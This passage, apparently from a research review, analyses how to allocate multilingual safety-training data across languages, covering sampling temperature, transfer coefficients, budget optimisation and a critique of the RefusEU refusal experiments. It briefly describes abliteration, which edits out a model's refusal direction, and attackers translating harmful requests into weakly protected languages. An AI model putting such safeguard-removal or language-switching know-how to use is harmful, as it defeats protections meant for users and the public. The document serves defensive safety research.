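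Li and colleagues did the reverse and gave the small languages more weight at the start. Their Cooldown method uses τ = 5 for the first half of training and τ = 1 for the second. In a language model trained on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, Cooldown had a loss of 2.94 on Swahili, compared with 3.12 for a constant τ = 5 and 3.26 for a version of Choi's method. Its loss on English was 2.75, slightly worse than the 2.67 from proportional sampling.

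Neither of the more recent studies settles whether the order of training data matters. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* describes training with about 37% English at first and about 70% later. The resulting model caught up on English benchmarks with a model trained on over 70% English throughout, and stayed ahead of it on multilingual ones. But it was also trained on more non-English text overall, which could explain its multilingual advantage without any effect of order. Foroutan and colleagues tested schedules that introduced languages in steps, and the non-English languages ended with nearly the same loss under all of them. English did better under some schedules, which the team attributed to the larger amount of English in those schedules.

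Safety training already resembles the second phase of Choi's method, since it is a short run on a model that has learned from an enormous amount of high-resource text. Giving low-resource languages a high share could therefore be less risky in safety training than in pretraining. But there are so few safety examples that even a short run can repeat them many times.

### Drawing examples more often or weighting them more

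A developer who wants Swahili to count for more can draw Swahili examples more often (*resampling*), or can draw them at the proportional rate and multiply their loss by a number greater than 1 (*loss weighting*). Many researchers have treated the two as interchangeable. Li and colleagues showed that they are equivalent on average if the weight is

$$w_l = \frac{p_l(\tau)}{p_l(1)}$$

which is the share the language should have divided by its proportional share. In the worked example at τ = 2, the weights are 0.71 for English, 1.63 for Spanish, 3.16 for Hindi and 6.32 for Swahili.

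However, training updates the model after each small batch, not on the average over all the data, and the two methods differ from batch to batch. In a batch of 32 examples drawn at the proportional rate, each example has a 1% chance of being Swahili, so nearly three batches in four contain no Swahili. When a Swahili example appears, its gradient is 6.3 times as large as it would be unweighted. Matching uniform sampling would require a factor of 25.

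Li and colleagues proved that loss weighting makes the updates at least as noisy as resampling does, and that the difference grows with τ. If the updates from different languages are about the same size, the noise from weighting grows with

$$\sum_l \frac{p_l(\tau)^2}{p_l(1)}$$

This is 1 for proportional sampling. In the example it rises to 1.6 at τ = 2, 4.1 at τ = 5 and 8.3 for uniform shares.

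They then compared the methods on a translation model with 56 million Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient norm, which measures how much the size of the updates differs between batches, was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling. Resampling learned faster but was more likely to overfit Romanian at high values of τ. With enough training, the two methods reached about the same loss.

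Resampling has another advantage when the budget for a safety run is smaller than the stock. In the example at τ = 2, it shows the model up to 632 different Swahili examples, while weighting shows it about 100 and counts each one 6.3 times. That advantage disappears when the developer already uses the whole stock, because neither method can add new examples.

### Stocks that reflect who wrote the data

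The amount of pretraining data in a language reflects how much people have written online in that language, but the amount of safety data mostly depends on who collected it. There is a lot of English safety data because researchers have already published English collections. For other datasets, the makers often chose equal numbers for each language. XSafety has the same number of queries in each of its ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 types of safety issue, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* takes all of its multilingual training queries from XSafety. Neuwinger and colleagues made a template from every seed prompt in each of their training languages, and 109,425 of the possible 110,000 passed their checks.

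When every language has the same amount of data, the formula gives equal shares at every τ. Developers who train on such datasets are therefore sampling uniformly, whether or not they considered a temperature.

Temperature sampling also can't give a language a larger share to reflect greater risk to its users. At any positive τ, a language with a smaller stock never gets more than one with a larger stock. Even if a model fails ten times as often in Swahili as in English, raising τ gives Swahili at most an equal share. Raising τ can also take examples from the language with more failures. Apertus 70B failed far more often in Polish than in Zulu, so moving examples from Polish to Zulu because Zulu has fewer would do exactly that. Allocating the budget by expected benefit requires failure rates, which the formula leaves out.

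In the formula, $n_l$ could also be the number of people who write to the model in each language, rather than the number of existing examples. Proportional sampling would then give every user equal weight, uniform sampling would give every language equal weight, and values of τ in between would be compromises. Chung and colleagues raise a similar idea for pretraining when they ask whether a fair mixture should count languages or speakers. For safety data, usage is probably a better starting point than the number of examples that happen to exist, although it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

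### Enlarging a stock by translation

Safety developers can translate their English examples into Yoruba, whereas pretraining developers can't easily find more Yoruba text. In the worked example, translating 80,000 English examples into the other three languages would give all four at least 80,000. No language would run out of examples, so UniMax would give the same result as uniform sampling.

The cap would then miss another kind of repetition, because if the developer draws 2,500 examples per language from the same English originals, the model may see the same request in four languages. Neuwinger and colleagues generated up to 15 harmful variants per language, so a single seed could yield 660. They stopped at 15 because more paraphrases or ways of filling the slots gave diminishing gains in diversity and quality. It is unknown how 660 such variants compare with 660 separate requests, or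 with 660 passes over one request. A developer worried about memorisation could cap draws per seed as well as passes per language.

The number of passes a model can make over its data before getting worse probably also differs from pretraining. In Chung and colleagues' example, the model would make 100 passes over the data for the smallest languages, while the Apertus team saw safety get worse after repeating instruction-formatted text only five times. Neuwinger and colleagues used one pass for supervised fine-tuning and three for preference training.

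A model that overfits to safety data could refuse the harmful requests it saw in training but answer new ones. Its training loss would still look good, and so would its results on a test set made from paraphrases of the training requests. Neuwinger and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their data by seed, using 2,000 seeds for training and keeping the other 500, along with every translation and variant of them, for testing.

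Translation can also lower the quality of the available data. Foroutan and colleagues recommend collecting and cleaning data in low-resource languages before working on elaborate balancing. Their evidence comes from web text in pretraining, but a mistranslated harmful request could do similar damage, because the model would learn to refuse something that no user would write.

### Equal examples are not equal tokens

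In supervised fine-tuning, developers often average the loss over tokens, so a language whose text breaks into more tokens can have more influence than its share of examples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which GPT-4's tokenizer needed 1.9 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, 2.5 times as many for Vietnamese and 11.7 times as many for Burmese.

Suppose a developer trains on the same number of examples in English, Chinese and Burmese, and an answer that takes 100 tokens in English takes 190 in Chinese and 1,170 in Burmese. English would then have a third of the examples but only 7% of the answer tokens, while Burmese would have 80%. Giving each language equal tokens would instead mean almost 12 English examples for every Burmese one, which would be a poor choice if the aim is to show the model a wide range of harmful requests in Burmese.

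The size of the problem depends on the tokenizer. Lee and colleagues trained several on the same data for 11 languages. With a vocabulary of about 90,000 tokens, the standard method produced on average 1.73 times as many tokens per sentence as in English, while a method designed to treat languages more evenly produced 1.24 times as many. The second method slightly lowered performance on English tests. Safety developers usually can't change the tokenizer, but they can average the loss within each example before averaging across examples, so that a long Burmese refusal counts as much as a short English one.

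Refusals also tend to be shorter than helpful answers. Neuwinger and colleagues computed the loss only on the model's answers, not the prompts. Under token averaging, a language with many refusals and few helpful answers would get less training weight than its share of the rows. Preference training with DPO is less sensitive to response length because its loss has one term per pair of responses.

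### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one model on several safety mixtures that differ only in the sampling temperature τ. Existing work has compared a balanced safety mixture with an English-only one, but not the mixtures in between. The evidence that a mild τ is a good compromise therefore comes from perplexity and translation scores. Refusal of harmful requests might transfer between languages more easily than vocabulary and grammar do, in which case the choice of τ would matter less. Refusal might also require a minimum number of examples in each language, and proportional sampling could then fail badly for the languages with the least data.

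Such an experiment would take much less compute than the pretraining sweeps. A developer could fix the total number of harmful and benign examples, choose τ = 1, 2, 5 and uniform, and train a few models at each setting to measure how much results vary by chance. The seed examples would have to be the same across settings, or at least equally diverse, so that raising τ didn't add new content while changing the language shares. Each language would need several hundred independent test requests to detect a five-point difference in ASR.

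The tests should also include harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared safety-trained models with versions with their refusal behaviour removed. In two of the four model families, safety training reduced harmful answers by fairly similar amounts across languages but reduced helpfulness more outside English. If a sweep recorded only ASR, we could choose the τ that gives Swahili speakers the fewest harmful answers without noticing that it also gives them the least useful ones.

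## Dividing a fixed budget by marginal gain

Developers can use measured failure rates to decide which language should get the next safety example. The drop in failures from one more example is its *marginal gain*, which usually shrinks as examples accumulate.

Take an invented case with 1,000 safety examples to divide between English and Swahili. Before training, the model's ASR is 5% in English and 20% in Swahili. Each language's ASR then falls with its number of examples $n$:

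$$f(n) = f_0\,e^{-n/500}$$

Here $f_0$ is the starting ASR, and every 347 examples halve it. At an ASR of $f$, the marginal gain is $f/500$, so the first Swahili example lowers the Swahili ASR by 0.04 points and the first English example lowers the English ASR by 0.01.

The developer can assign the examples one at a time, each to the language with the larger marginal gain. The first 693 go to Swahili, which brings its ASR down to 5%. The gains are then equal, so the developer splits the remaining 307 evenly. English ends up with about 153 examples and Swahili with 847, and the ASR is 3.7% in both. An equal split would leave 1.8% in English and 7.4% in Swahili, for a higher average of 4.6%.

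Real safety examples also affect the model's behaviour in other languages. Let $x_k$ be the number of examples in language $k$, and let $t_{k \to l}$ be the value of one of them for language $l$, as a fraction of the value of an example in $l$ itself. Language $l$ then has the equivalent of

$$n_l = \sum_k t_{k \to l}\, x_k$$

examples, with $t_{l \to l} = 1$. A coefficient of 0.5 from English to Swahili means that two English examples do as much for Swahili as one Swahili example. The developer's problem is to choose the $x_k$ that minimise

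$$\sum_l w_l f_l(n_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_k = B, \quad x_k \ge 0$$

where $B$ is the budget and $w_l$ is the importance of language $l$. The marginal gain of an example in $k$ now adds up its effects everywhere:

$$G_k = \sum_l w_l\, t_{k \to l}\, |f_l'(n_l)|$$

At the best division, every language that gets examples has the same $G_k$, and any language that gets none has an equal or lower $G_k$. Otherwise the developer could lower the total by moving an example to a language with a higher $G_k$.

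### What to minimise

The choice of weights $w_l$ determines how much failures in each language count. Equal weights minimise the average ASR over languages, as in the example. Weights proportional to the number of users minimise the chance that a typical user gets a harmful answer.

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, weight each language in proportion to its number of speakers raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives every speaker equal weight, an exponent of 0 gives every language equal weight, and values in between give intermediate weightings. In their figures for India, Hindi has 692 million speakers and Bodo 1.6 million, so Hindi's weight is about 430 times Bodo's at an exponent of 1 and 21 times at 0.5.

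If nine in ten users of the invented model write in English, weighting by users allocates 703 examples to English and 297 to Swahili. The ASR is then 1.2% in English and 11.0% in Swahili. Without transfer, the ratio of the two rates at the optimum is always the inverse of the ratio of the weights, so a harmful request is nine times as likely to get a harmful answer in Swahili as in English.

A developer who objects to that could try to minimise the gap between languages. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in loss across languages. Khanuja and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all languages perform equally and approaches 1 when one language accounts for all the performance.

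Gap measures have two problems for safety. First, they ignore how high the ASRs are. Giving Swahili 693 examples and discarding the other 307 would leave both languages with an ASR of 5%, and the gap would be zero, just as it is when both are at 3.7%. Second, the Gini coefficient depends on whether the developer counts harmful answers or safe ones. Two languages with ASRs of 2% and 4% have a Gini of 0.17 on harmful answers and 0.005 on safe ones. A gap measure therefore makes more sense alongside the average than in place of it.

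The remaining option is to minimise the ASR of the worst language. *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of research on Indian languages, describes a 2021 proposal by Choudhury and Deshpande to choose among multilingual models in this way. They argued from fairness, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. Safety adds another reason because an attacker can choose the language. Someone who wants bomb-making instructions can translate the request into any language and translate the answer back, whereas a Swahili speaker with an ordinary question can't easily switch to Finnish to get a better answer.

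The best defence depends on how the attacker behaves and how much failures overlap across languages. An attacker who knows the weakest language and uses only it succeeds at a rate equal to that language's attack success rate (ASR). An attacker who tries every language succeeds if any attempt works. If failures in different languages were independent and rare, this attacker's chance of success would be close to the sum of the ASRs, so minimising the average ASR would be the right defence. If every request that works in a safer language also works in the weakest one, trying the other languages doesn't raise the attacker's chance of success.

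Real models seem to be in between. Neuwinger and colleagues got at least one harmful answer from Qwen3.5-27B on 42.5% of their HarmBench requests. If the variants of each request had failed independently, the figure would have been around 97%.

Minimising the worst ASR can also raise one language's ASR by more than it lowers another's. Suppose poor translation makes each Swahili example a tenth as effective, and there is no transfer between languages. With a budget of 1,000 examples, the lowest average ASR comes from 507 English and 493 Swahili examples, which give ASRs of 1.8% and 18.1% respectively. Minimising the worst ASR puts all 1,000 into Swahili and gives 5.0% and 16.4%. This raises the English ASR by 3.2 points to lower the Swahili one by 1.7, and the money would be better spent on a translator. Minimising the worst ASR is also sensitive to noisy estimates, since a language may have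 the highest measured ASR only because of which prompts were sampled.

### How transfer changes the answer

The best way to divide the same 1,000 examples depends heavily on the transfer coefficients. Each cell below gives the number of English examples, followed by the resulting ASRs in English and Swahili.

| Transfer | Lowest average | Lowest worst-language ASR | Lowest user-weighted ASR (90% English) |
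|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 (3.7%, 3.7%) | 153 (3.7%, 3.7%) | 703 (1.2%, 11.0%) |
| 0.5 in both directions | 0 (1.8%, 2.7%) | 0 (1.8%, 2.7%) | 905 (0.7%, 6.7%) |
| 0.5 from English to Swahili, 0.1 back | 358 (2.2%, 3.9%) | 148 (3.1%, 3.1%) | 1,000 (0.7%, 7.4%) |

When transfer is 0.5 in both directions, a Swahili example has its full effect in Swahili, where the problem is largest, and half that effect in English, so the whole budget goes to Swahili. English still improves from 5% to 1.8%. When little of the effect transfers from Swahili to English, English needs its own examples, which also help Swahili. The split with the lowest average then gives English 358 examples.

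Better transfer out of English has the opposite effect under the user-weighted aim. With 90% of users writing in English, it raises English's share from 703 to 905 or 1,000. A developer can therefore defend almost any mixture by choosing the aim and assuming a suitable transfer coefficient, since few developers have measured theirs.

Ignoring transfer altogether costs less than the table might suggest. This is the average ASR that several fixed divisions would produce:

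| English / Swahili examples | No transfer | 0.5 both ways | 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 153 / 847 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 500 / 500 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 10.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Best possible | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

A developer who assumed no transfer and chose 153 and 847 would be within about 0.1 points of the best average in all three cases. Even the equal split is never more than a point off. The only bad choice is to put the whole budget into English, which is the most common choice.

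Spending the whole budget on English can be right if transfer to Swahili is strong enough. If a Swahili example is worth 0.1 of an English one in English, then English should get the whole budget only when an English example is worth at least 0.84 of a Swahili one in Swahili. A developer who cares equally about both languages but trains only on English is in effect assuming that transfer is at least that strong.

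### Fixed-budget experiments outside safety

Safety research mostly lacks controlled comparisons that fix the total amount of data and change only how it is divided, but researchers in other areas of language technology have run them. In *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems*, Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues (2021) used a total of 4,500 training examples for a model that finds the answer to a question in a given text. The model had already trained on a large English question-answering set and its machine translations. They scored it with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100.

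| Extra training examples | Average F1 outside English | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 30.2 |
| 4,500 in one language (mean of 7 runs) | 72.3 | 17.1 |
| 1,500 in each of three languages (mean of 7 runs) | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| 500 in each language | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| 4,500 in each language, far over budget | 79.9 | 8.3 |

Spreading the budget evenly gave the best average and the smallest gap because returns within each language diminish quickly. In the last row, giving each language nine times as many examples added only 1.2 points. In a similar set of runs without the translated data, the first 90 examples, ten per language, raised the average from 58.0 to 64.2, while going from 900 examples to 4,500 added five points. The first few hundred examples in a new language therefore help far more than the next few thousand in one the mixture already covers.

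In the three-language runs, the languages with training examples averaged 78.9, and the others averaged 68.5. Debnath and colleagues estimated that the roughly 87,000 annotated examples in the dataset they used could have covered at least 19 languages instead of 9, raising the average across all 19 from 74 to about 78.

Khanuja and colleagues tried to beat the even split by calculating marginal gains. The task was finding the names of people, places and organisations in Indian-language text. They fine-tuned a model separately on each of seven source languages and tested it on ten target languages after every 320 examples. They fitted a curve of the form $a - b\,x^{-c}$, which rises quickly and then flattens, to each of the 70 language pairs. A greedy algorithm then assigned the budget one example at a time to the source language with the largest gain, defined as the rise in the speaker-weighted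 score plus the fall in the Gini coefficient.

The greedy division was close to uniform. With 5,000 examples and the MuRIL model, the shares ranged from 484 for Urdu to 848 for Tamil, where an equal share would be 714. Hindi has 19 times as many speakers as Malayalam but got slightly fewer examples (761 against 772). Across two models and budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, the greedy division scored higher than the even one in three cases, lower in two and the same in one, and the difference was never more than 0.5 points. Both scored far higher than English alone. With MuRIL, 1,000 examples divided by the greedy algorithm scored 73.6, while 10,000 English examples scored 70.5.

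The algorithm may cause part of this near-uniformity. It estimates each source language's gain from that language's own curve, as if the model had seen no other data. The estimated gain therefore falls only as that language's own count rises, which pushes the counts towards equality even if two languages teach the model the same thing. The Gini term had little effect, staying between 0.58 and 0.61 for every division of the budget. Khanuja and colleagues computed it over 23 languages and scored those without a test set as zero. If 13 of the 23 score zero and the other ten tie, the coefficient is 0.57.

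In *Budget-Xfer*, Idris, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) studied how to divide a budget among source languages when the target language gets no examples. They trained models to find names or classify sentiment and tested them on Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. The 288 runs covered two models, two budgets per task and four rules for dividing the data. One rule put all the data into the source language most similar to the target. The other three spread it over five source languages, chosen by similarity, by similarity and variety, or at random.

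The single source had the lowest mean F1, 0.472 against 0.572 for the others, mainly because it ran out of data. It used only 57% of its budget on average, because the most similar language often had few annotated sentences. For Hausa sentiment, the best source was Swahili, which had 1,810 sentences for a budget of 5,000. In the one case where the best source had enough data (Hausa as the source for Swahili sentiment), the single source beat all the mixtures.

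Among the rules that used five sources, how the budget was split mattered little. Equal shares did as well as shares proportional to similarity, and even randomly chosen sources came within about two points of the best rule on average. Larger budgets also barely helped. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 sentences on the name-finding task changed the mean F1 by less than 0.01.

Each comparison had only nine pairs of runs, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a difference that a developer would care about. For sentiment at the smaller budget, similar sources beat random ones by 8 points, with a confidence interval from 2 points worse to 18 points better.

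A developer with translated safety data would rarely run out of examples in any one language, so the main reason the single source failed wouldn't apply. Running out of distinct seed prompts could still cause a similar problem.

*On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models* (Moniz, Patra and Gormley, 2022) uses *active learning* to divide the labelling budget across languages. Annotators label a small first batch, the model trains on it, and the model's confidence then determines which unlabelled examples they label next. For sentiment, the first batch had 300 sentences, and annotators labelled 300 more in each of three rounds. No language had a quota, so the shares depended on where the model was least certain.

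On the name-finding task, annotators first labelled extra English text, then moved towards Spanish and German, where the model was further from its best possible score. This raised the average from 79.1 to 80.5, but the same approach added only 0.2 points on sentiment. Training one model on all the languages mattered more. With random examples, a joint model scored 73.8% on sentiment, while separate models that shared the budget equally averaged 67.7%. Spending the whole budget on one language gave 66.2% to 72.5%, depending on the language.

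A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to where safety data is needed, because the model may be confident in every word as it explains in Zulu how to make a poison. A safety team could still buy data in rounds, but it would have to choose each new batch by the attack success rate of the previous version of the model.

These experiments, like the invented example, suggest that leaving a language out hurts performance, while the exact shares among the included languages make little difference. But refusal may behave differently from answering questions or finding names. It could spread to new languages after a few English examples, or it could need a minimum number of examples in each language, and the size of the transfer coefficients would show which.

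### Estimating the transfer coefficients

Pretraining researchers have measured transfer most thoroughly. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models on equal parts of two languages and compared them with models trained on one. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 language table. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main chart, more than any other language, but it benefited less from the others. Languages that share a script tended to help each other more. A case like the third row of the worked example, with strong transfer out of English and weak transfer back, is therefore plausible, at least for predicting text.

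Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, went on to solve the allocation problem for pretraining. Their formula gives each language an effective share, made up of its own share plus what it gains from the others:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \Big(\sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{j \to i}\, r_j\Big)\big(1 - e^{-\eta_i r_i}\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is language $i$'s share of the tokens, $\alpha_{j \to i}$ is the strength of transfer from language $j$, and $\eta_i$ controls how quickly transfer takes effect. They then chose shares that made the marginal benefit as equal across languages as the transfer between them allowed. Fitting the formula takes six training runs per language, or 96 for their 16 languages.

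The calculated shares gave a modest improvement over uniform ones. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored higher with the calculated shares on most benchmarks, for example 41.7 against 40.1 on a reasoning test. The model trained with uniform shares did better on a knowledge test in Chinese (34.8 against 33.7).

The formula doesn't carry over directly to safety data. When a language has no tokens of its own, the last factor is zero and the language gains nothing from the others, so the formula can't describe English refusals spreading to a language with no safety examples. Guo and colleagues also found that transfer was too unstable to predict accurately below 25 billion tokens, and that it weakened as the total grew. A safety run uses a tiny fraction of that many tokens, though it starts from a model that already knows the languages.

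*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* notes that little work has systematically tested whether refusal alignment in one language generalises to others. Many experiments show that safety training affects held-out languages, but not how much each source language contributed. For instance, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* trains on four languages and tests on ten, so its results can't separate the effects of the four.

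Measuring a coefficient takes two more training runs per pair of languages. The developer trains one copy of the model on 500 Swahili examples and another on 500 English ones, then tests both in Swahili. If the exponential model holds,

$$t_{en \to sw} = \frac{\ln(f_0 / f_{en})}{\ln(f_0 / f_{sw})}$$

where $f_{en}$ and $f_{sw}$ are the Swahili ASRs after the English and the Swahili training. If the ASR falls from 20% to 12.1% with English data and to 7.4% with Swahili data, the coefficient is 0.5. Since each run can be tested in every language, ten languages need ten runs for the whole table, plus a test of the original model.

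The estimated coefficient is imprecise. With 500 independent test requests, a measured ASR of 12.1% has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the coefficient could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 even if the other two numbers were exact. A developer would probably get more reliable estimates by grouping languages, for example by script or family, and estimating one coefficient for each pair of groups.

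The coefficients also depend on the training method. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) pairs harmful requests in a high-resource language with their translations and concentrates parameter updates on the parts of the network that handle safety in both languages. This gave a lower average attack success rate than preference training and other cross-lingual methods on both base models tested. If a method like this increases transfer, the budget division that was right for ordinary fine-tuning may no longer be right.

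### Changing the shares as the model learns

A developer can watch the model during training and shift the shares as it improves, instead of estimating every curve in advance. Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, did this for *realignment*, which trains a model to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. They then fine-tuned the model on English tasks and tested it in 65 languages.

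Their method gives each language a score $w_l$ and turns the scores into sampling shares:

$$p_l = \frac{e^{w_l/T}}{\sum_k e^{w_k/T}}$$

A smaller $T$ concentrates the shares on the highest scores. The model trains for a fixed number of steps with these shares while the program records the loss in each language. The program then updates the scores and repeats the process.

One version updates the scores with a rule from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while still playing. Each language is a machine, and its payout is its loss:

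$$w_l = \bar r_l + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_l + 1}}$$

$\bar r_l$ is the language's average loss so far, $n_l$ is how often the program has sampled it, $t$ is the number of updates, and $c$ controls exploration. The second term is a bonus for rarely sampled languages. After 100 updates with $c = 0.1$, a language sampled 9 times gets a bonus of 0.07 and one sampled 99 times gets 0.02. Without the bonus, a language that happened to have a low loss early on might never be sampled again.

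With XLM-R Large, a 560-million-parameter model, the method raised the average score over three tasks from 67.1 with uniform sampling to 67.7. It beat uniform sampling in 64% of the individual comparisons, and the largest gains were in low-resource languages that the model had not seen in pretraining. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the average rose from 51.6 to 52.2, a gain smaller than the variation between random seeds, and the method beat uniform sampling in only 51% of the comparisons. A fixed set of 40 varied languages did better with Gemma, at 53.2.

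Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from finding better shares or from changing them over time. They learned the scores while the model was frozen, then trained the model with the resulting shares fixed. This did worse than adapting the shares throughout training, which suggests that the best shares change as the model does. But the differences were small, and the comparison used a single seed.

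A safety version would need a signal other than training loss, which measures how well the model reproduces the given refusals and may be a poor predictor of whether it refuses new requests. A badly translated Yoruba set could keep its loss high for the whole run, and the program would keep drawing more of it. The natural replacement is the attack success rate on held-out harmful requests, with a judge scoring the answers in each language.

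Even the ASR would be the wrong signal if the program favoured the language with the highest ASR. In the invented example, a high ASR and a high marginal gain coincide because examples work equally well in both languages. With the bad Swahili translations, the ASR stays at 16% or more while each example achieves almost nothing. A program that tracked the fall in ASR per example would shift towards English, though the fall between two noisy measurements is harder to estimate than the ASR itself.

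Responses to harmless requests need the same monitoring, because a model that refused everything in Hausa would have an ASR of zero there. Each language's score could include a penalty for new over-refusals, and setting its size would be another choice about whose interests matter.

With 12 languages, 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in each, and ten updates, this testing would require the model to write 72,000 answers for the judge to read. That is about twice the number of training samples in the balanced run of *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. The developer would also need a separate set of requests for the final evaluation, because the program would have optimized for the requests used for monitoring.

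## Balanced, high-resource and English-only mixtures compared

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* comes closest to directly testing language mixtures for refusals. The researchers trained Llama models on four mixtures of 12 European languages and measured the attack success rate (ASR) in all 12.

### The RefusEU experiment

The team built RefusEU, a dataset covering six languages they call high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they call low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Even Latvian has far more digital text than Yoruba or Hausa, so the results may not extend to languages like those.

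A language model wrote harmful prompts directly in each language, following instructions that named a crime and often a style, such as slang or role play. The team kept the prompts that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a refusal to each prompt, and a version of the model that no longer refuses wrote an answer. Each refusal and answer form a preference pair for DPO. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts.

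The starting models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, also no longer refused harmful requests, because other developers had changed them by *abliteration*. Abliteration compares a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, takes the average difference as the "refusal direction", and edits the weights so that the model can't use it. The team chose such models to see the effect of the new training data more clearly.

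| Training data | Pairs | ASR, 8B | ASR, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated model) | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| Balanced, all 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% |
| Meta's original chat model | | 10.25% | 3.01% |

In the team's results, the balanced mixture gave the lowest ASR of the four mixtures for the 70B model but the highest for the 8B model, although the team writes that it was lowest for both. On the 8B model, it did worse than the English-only mixture, which had a twelfth of the data.

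The results in the appendices match the results table rather than the text. The team also tested the 8B models on two public sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. On RTP-LX, the balanced mixture was again the worst, at 2.23%, and the English-only mixture was the best, at 0.99%. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, the high-resource mixture was the best, at 2.48%, the balanced one scored 3.04%, and the one without English was the worst, at 3.34%. So the balanced mixture wasn't the best for the 8B model on any of the three tests.

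For the 70B model, most of the balanced mixture's benefit over English-only training was in low-resource languages. Average ASR in the six high-resource languages was 0.17% for the balanced model and 1.17% for the English-only model. In the six low-resource languages, it was 0.77% and 9.06%. Slovenian had the largest gap, at 1.47% after balanced training and 19.80% after English-only training. The English-only 70B model was less safe on average than Meta's original.

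Comparisons with Meta's original models are shaky, though, because the main table lists an ASR of 2.25% in Polish for the original 8B model, while the appendix lists 13.21%.

### More languages also meant more data

The mixtures differ in size as well as in language shares. The 70B results improve steadily with the number of pairs, from 5.12% with 2,889 pairs to 0.47% with 34,668, but the improvement could come from more languages, more pairs or both.

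The larger mixtures had two other advantages. All runs made three passes over their data, so the balanced model trained for about 12 times as many steps as the English-only one. The team also wrote new prompts in each language instead of translating one set, so the balanced model saw a wider range of requests. Comparing the four mixtures therefore doesn't show whether a developer who can afford only 2,889 pairs should buy them all in English or buy about 240 in each language.

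The team also reports only one run per mixture, so some differences may be due to chance in training. Removing English from the balanced mixture raised the 70B model's ASR in Polish from 0.55% to 8.25%, although the Polish data were the same. That rise is well beyond the margin of error of about 1.4 points from 1,400 prompts. ASR barely changed in Czech (0.47% to 0.60%) and fell in Slovak (0.71% to 0.42%). English data seem unlikely to matter so much for Polish alone, so the rise may be a quirk of a single run. If so, the ranking of the 8B mixtures means little, since their averages all lie within 1.4 points of each other.

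The test prompts came from the same generation process as the training prompts, which probably makes the models look safer than they would on unfamiliar requests. The two public sets, RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts, are a partial check. The abliterated 8B model averaged an ASR of 18.1% on RTP-LX and 19.3% on PolygloToxicityPrompts, and no trained version averaged more than 3.4% on either. But the team ran these tests only in RefusEU's own languages, so they don't show whether the refusals carry over to other languages. A model that refused everything would also have an ASR of 0% on the RefusEU test.

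### Training on one language at a time

The team also trained the 8B model on each language alone. Each run used 2,889 pairs, so only the language varied, which makes these runs more useful for deciding allocation than the four mixtures. The third column shows the team's results averaged over the other 11 languages.

| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the other 11 | ASR in that language after English-only training |
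|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 6.2% |

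Latvian and Lithuanian data transferred worst. After training on Latvian alone, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English prompts and 33% of Polish ones. After training on Lithuanian, it gave harmful answers to 26.6% of English prompts.

In 7 of the other 11 languages, English-only training gave a lower ASR than training on the language itself. If ASR falls exponentially with the number of examples, an English pair was equivalent to between 0.65 (French) and 1.97 (Portuguese) pairs in the target language, with a median of 1.13. In English, a Latvian pair was equivalent to only about 0.17 of an English pair. Based on these numbers, a developer training this 8B model on 2,889 pairs should make nearly all of them English.

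The team also reports better transfer between related languages. Training on Spanish gave an ASR of 1.93% in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese gave 2.07% in Spanish, both much lower than most results in the same runs. But training on English gave 0.36% and 0.43%, so even here a related language wasn't the best source.

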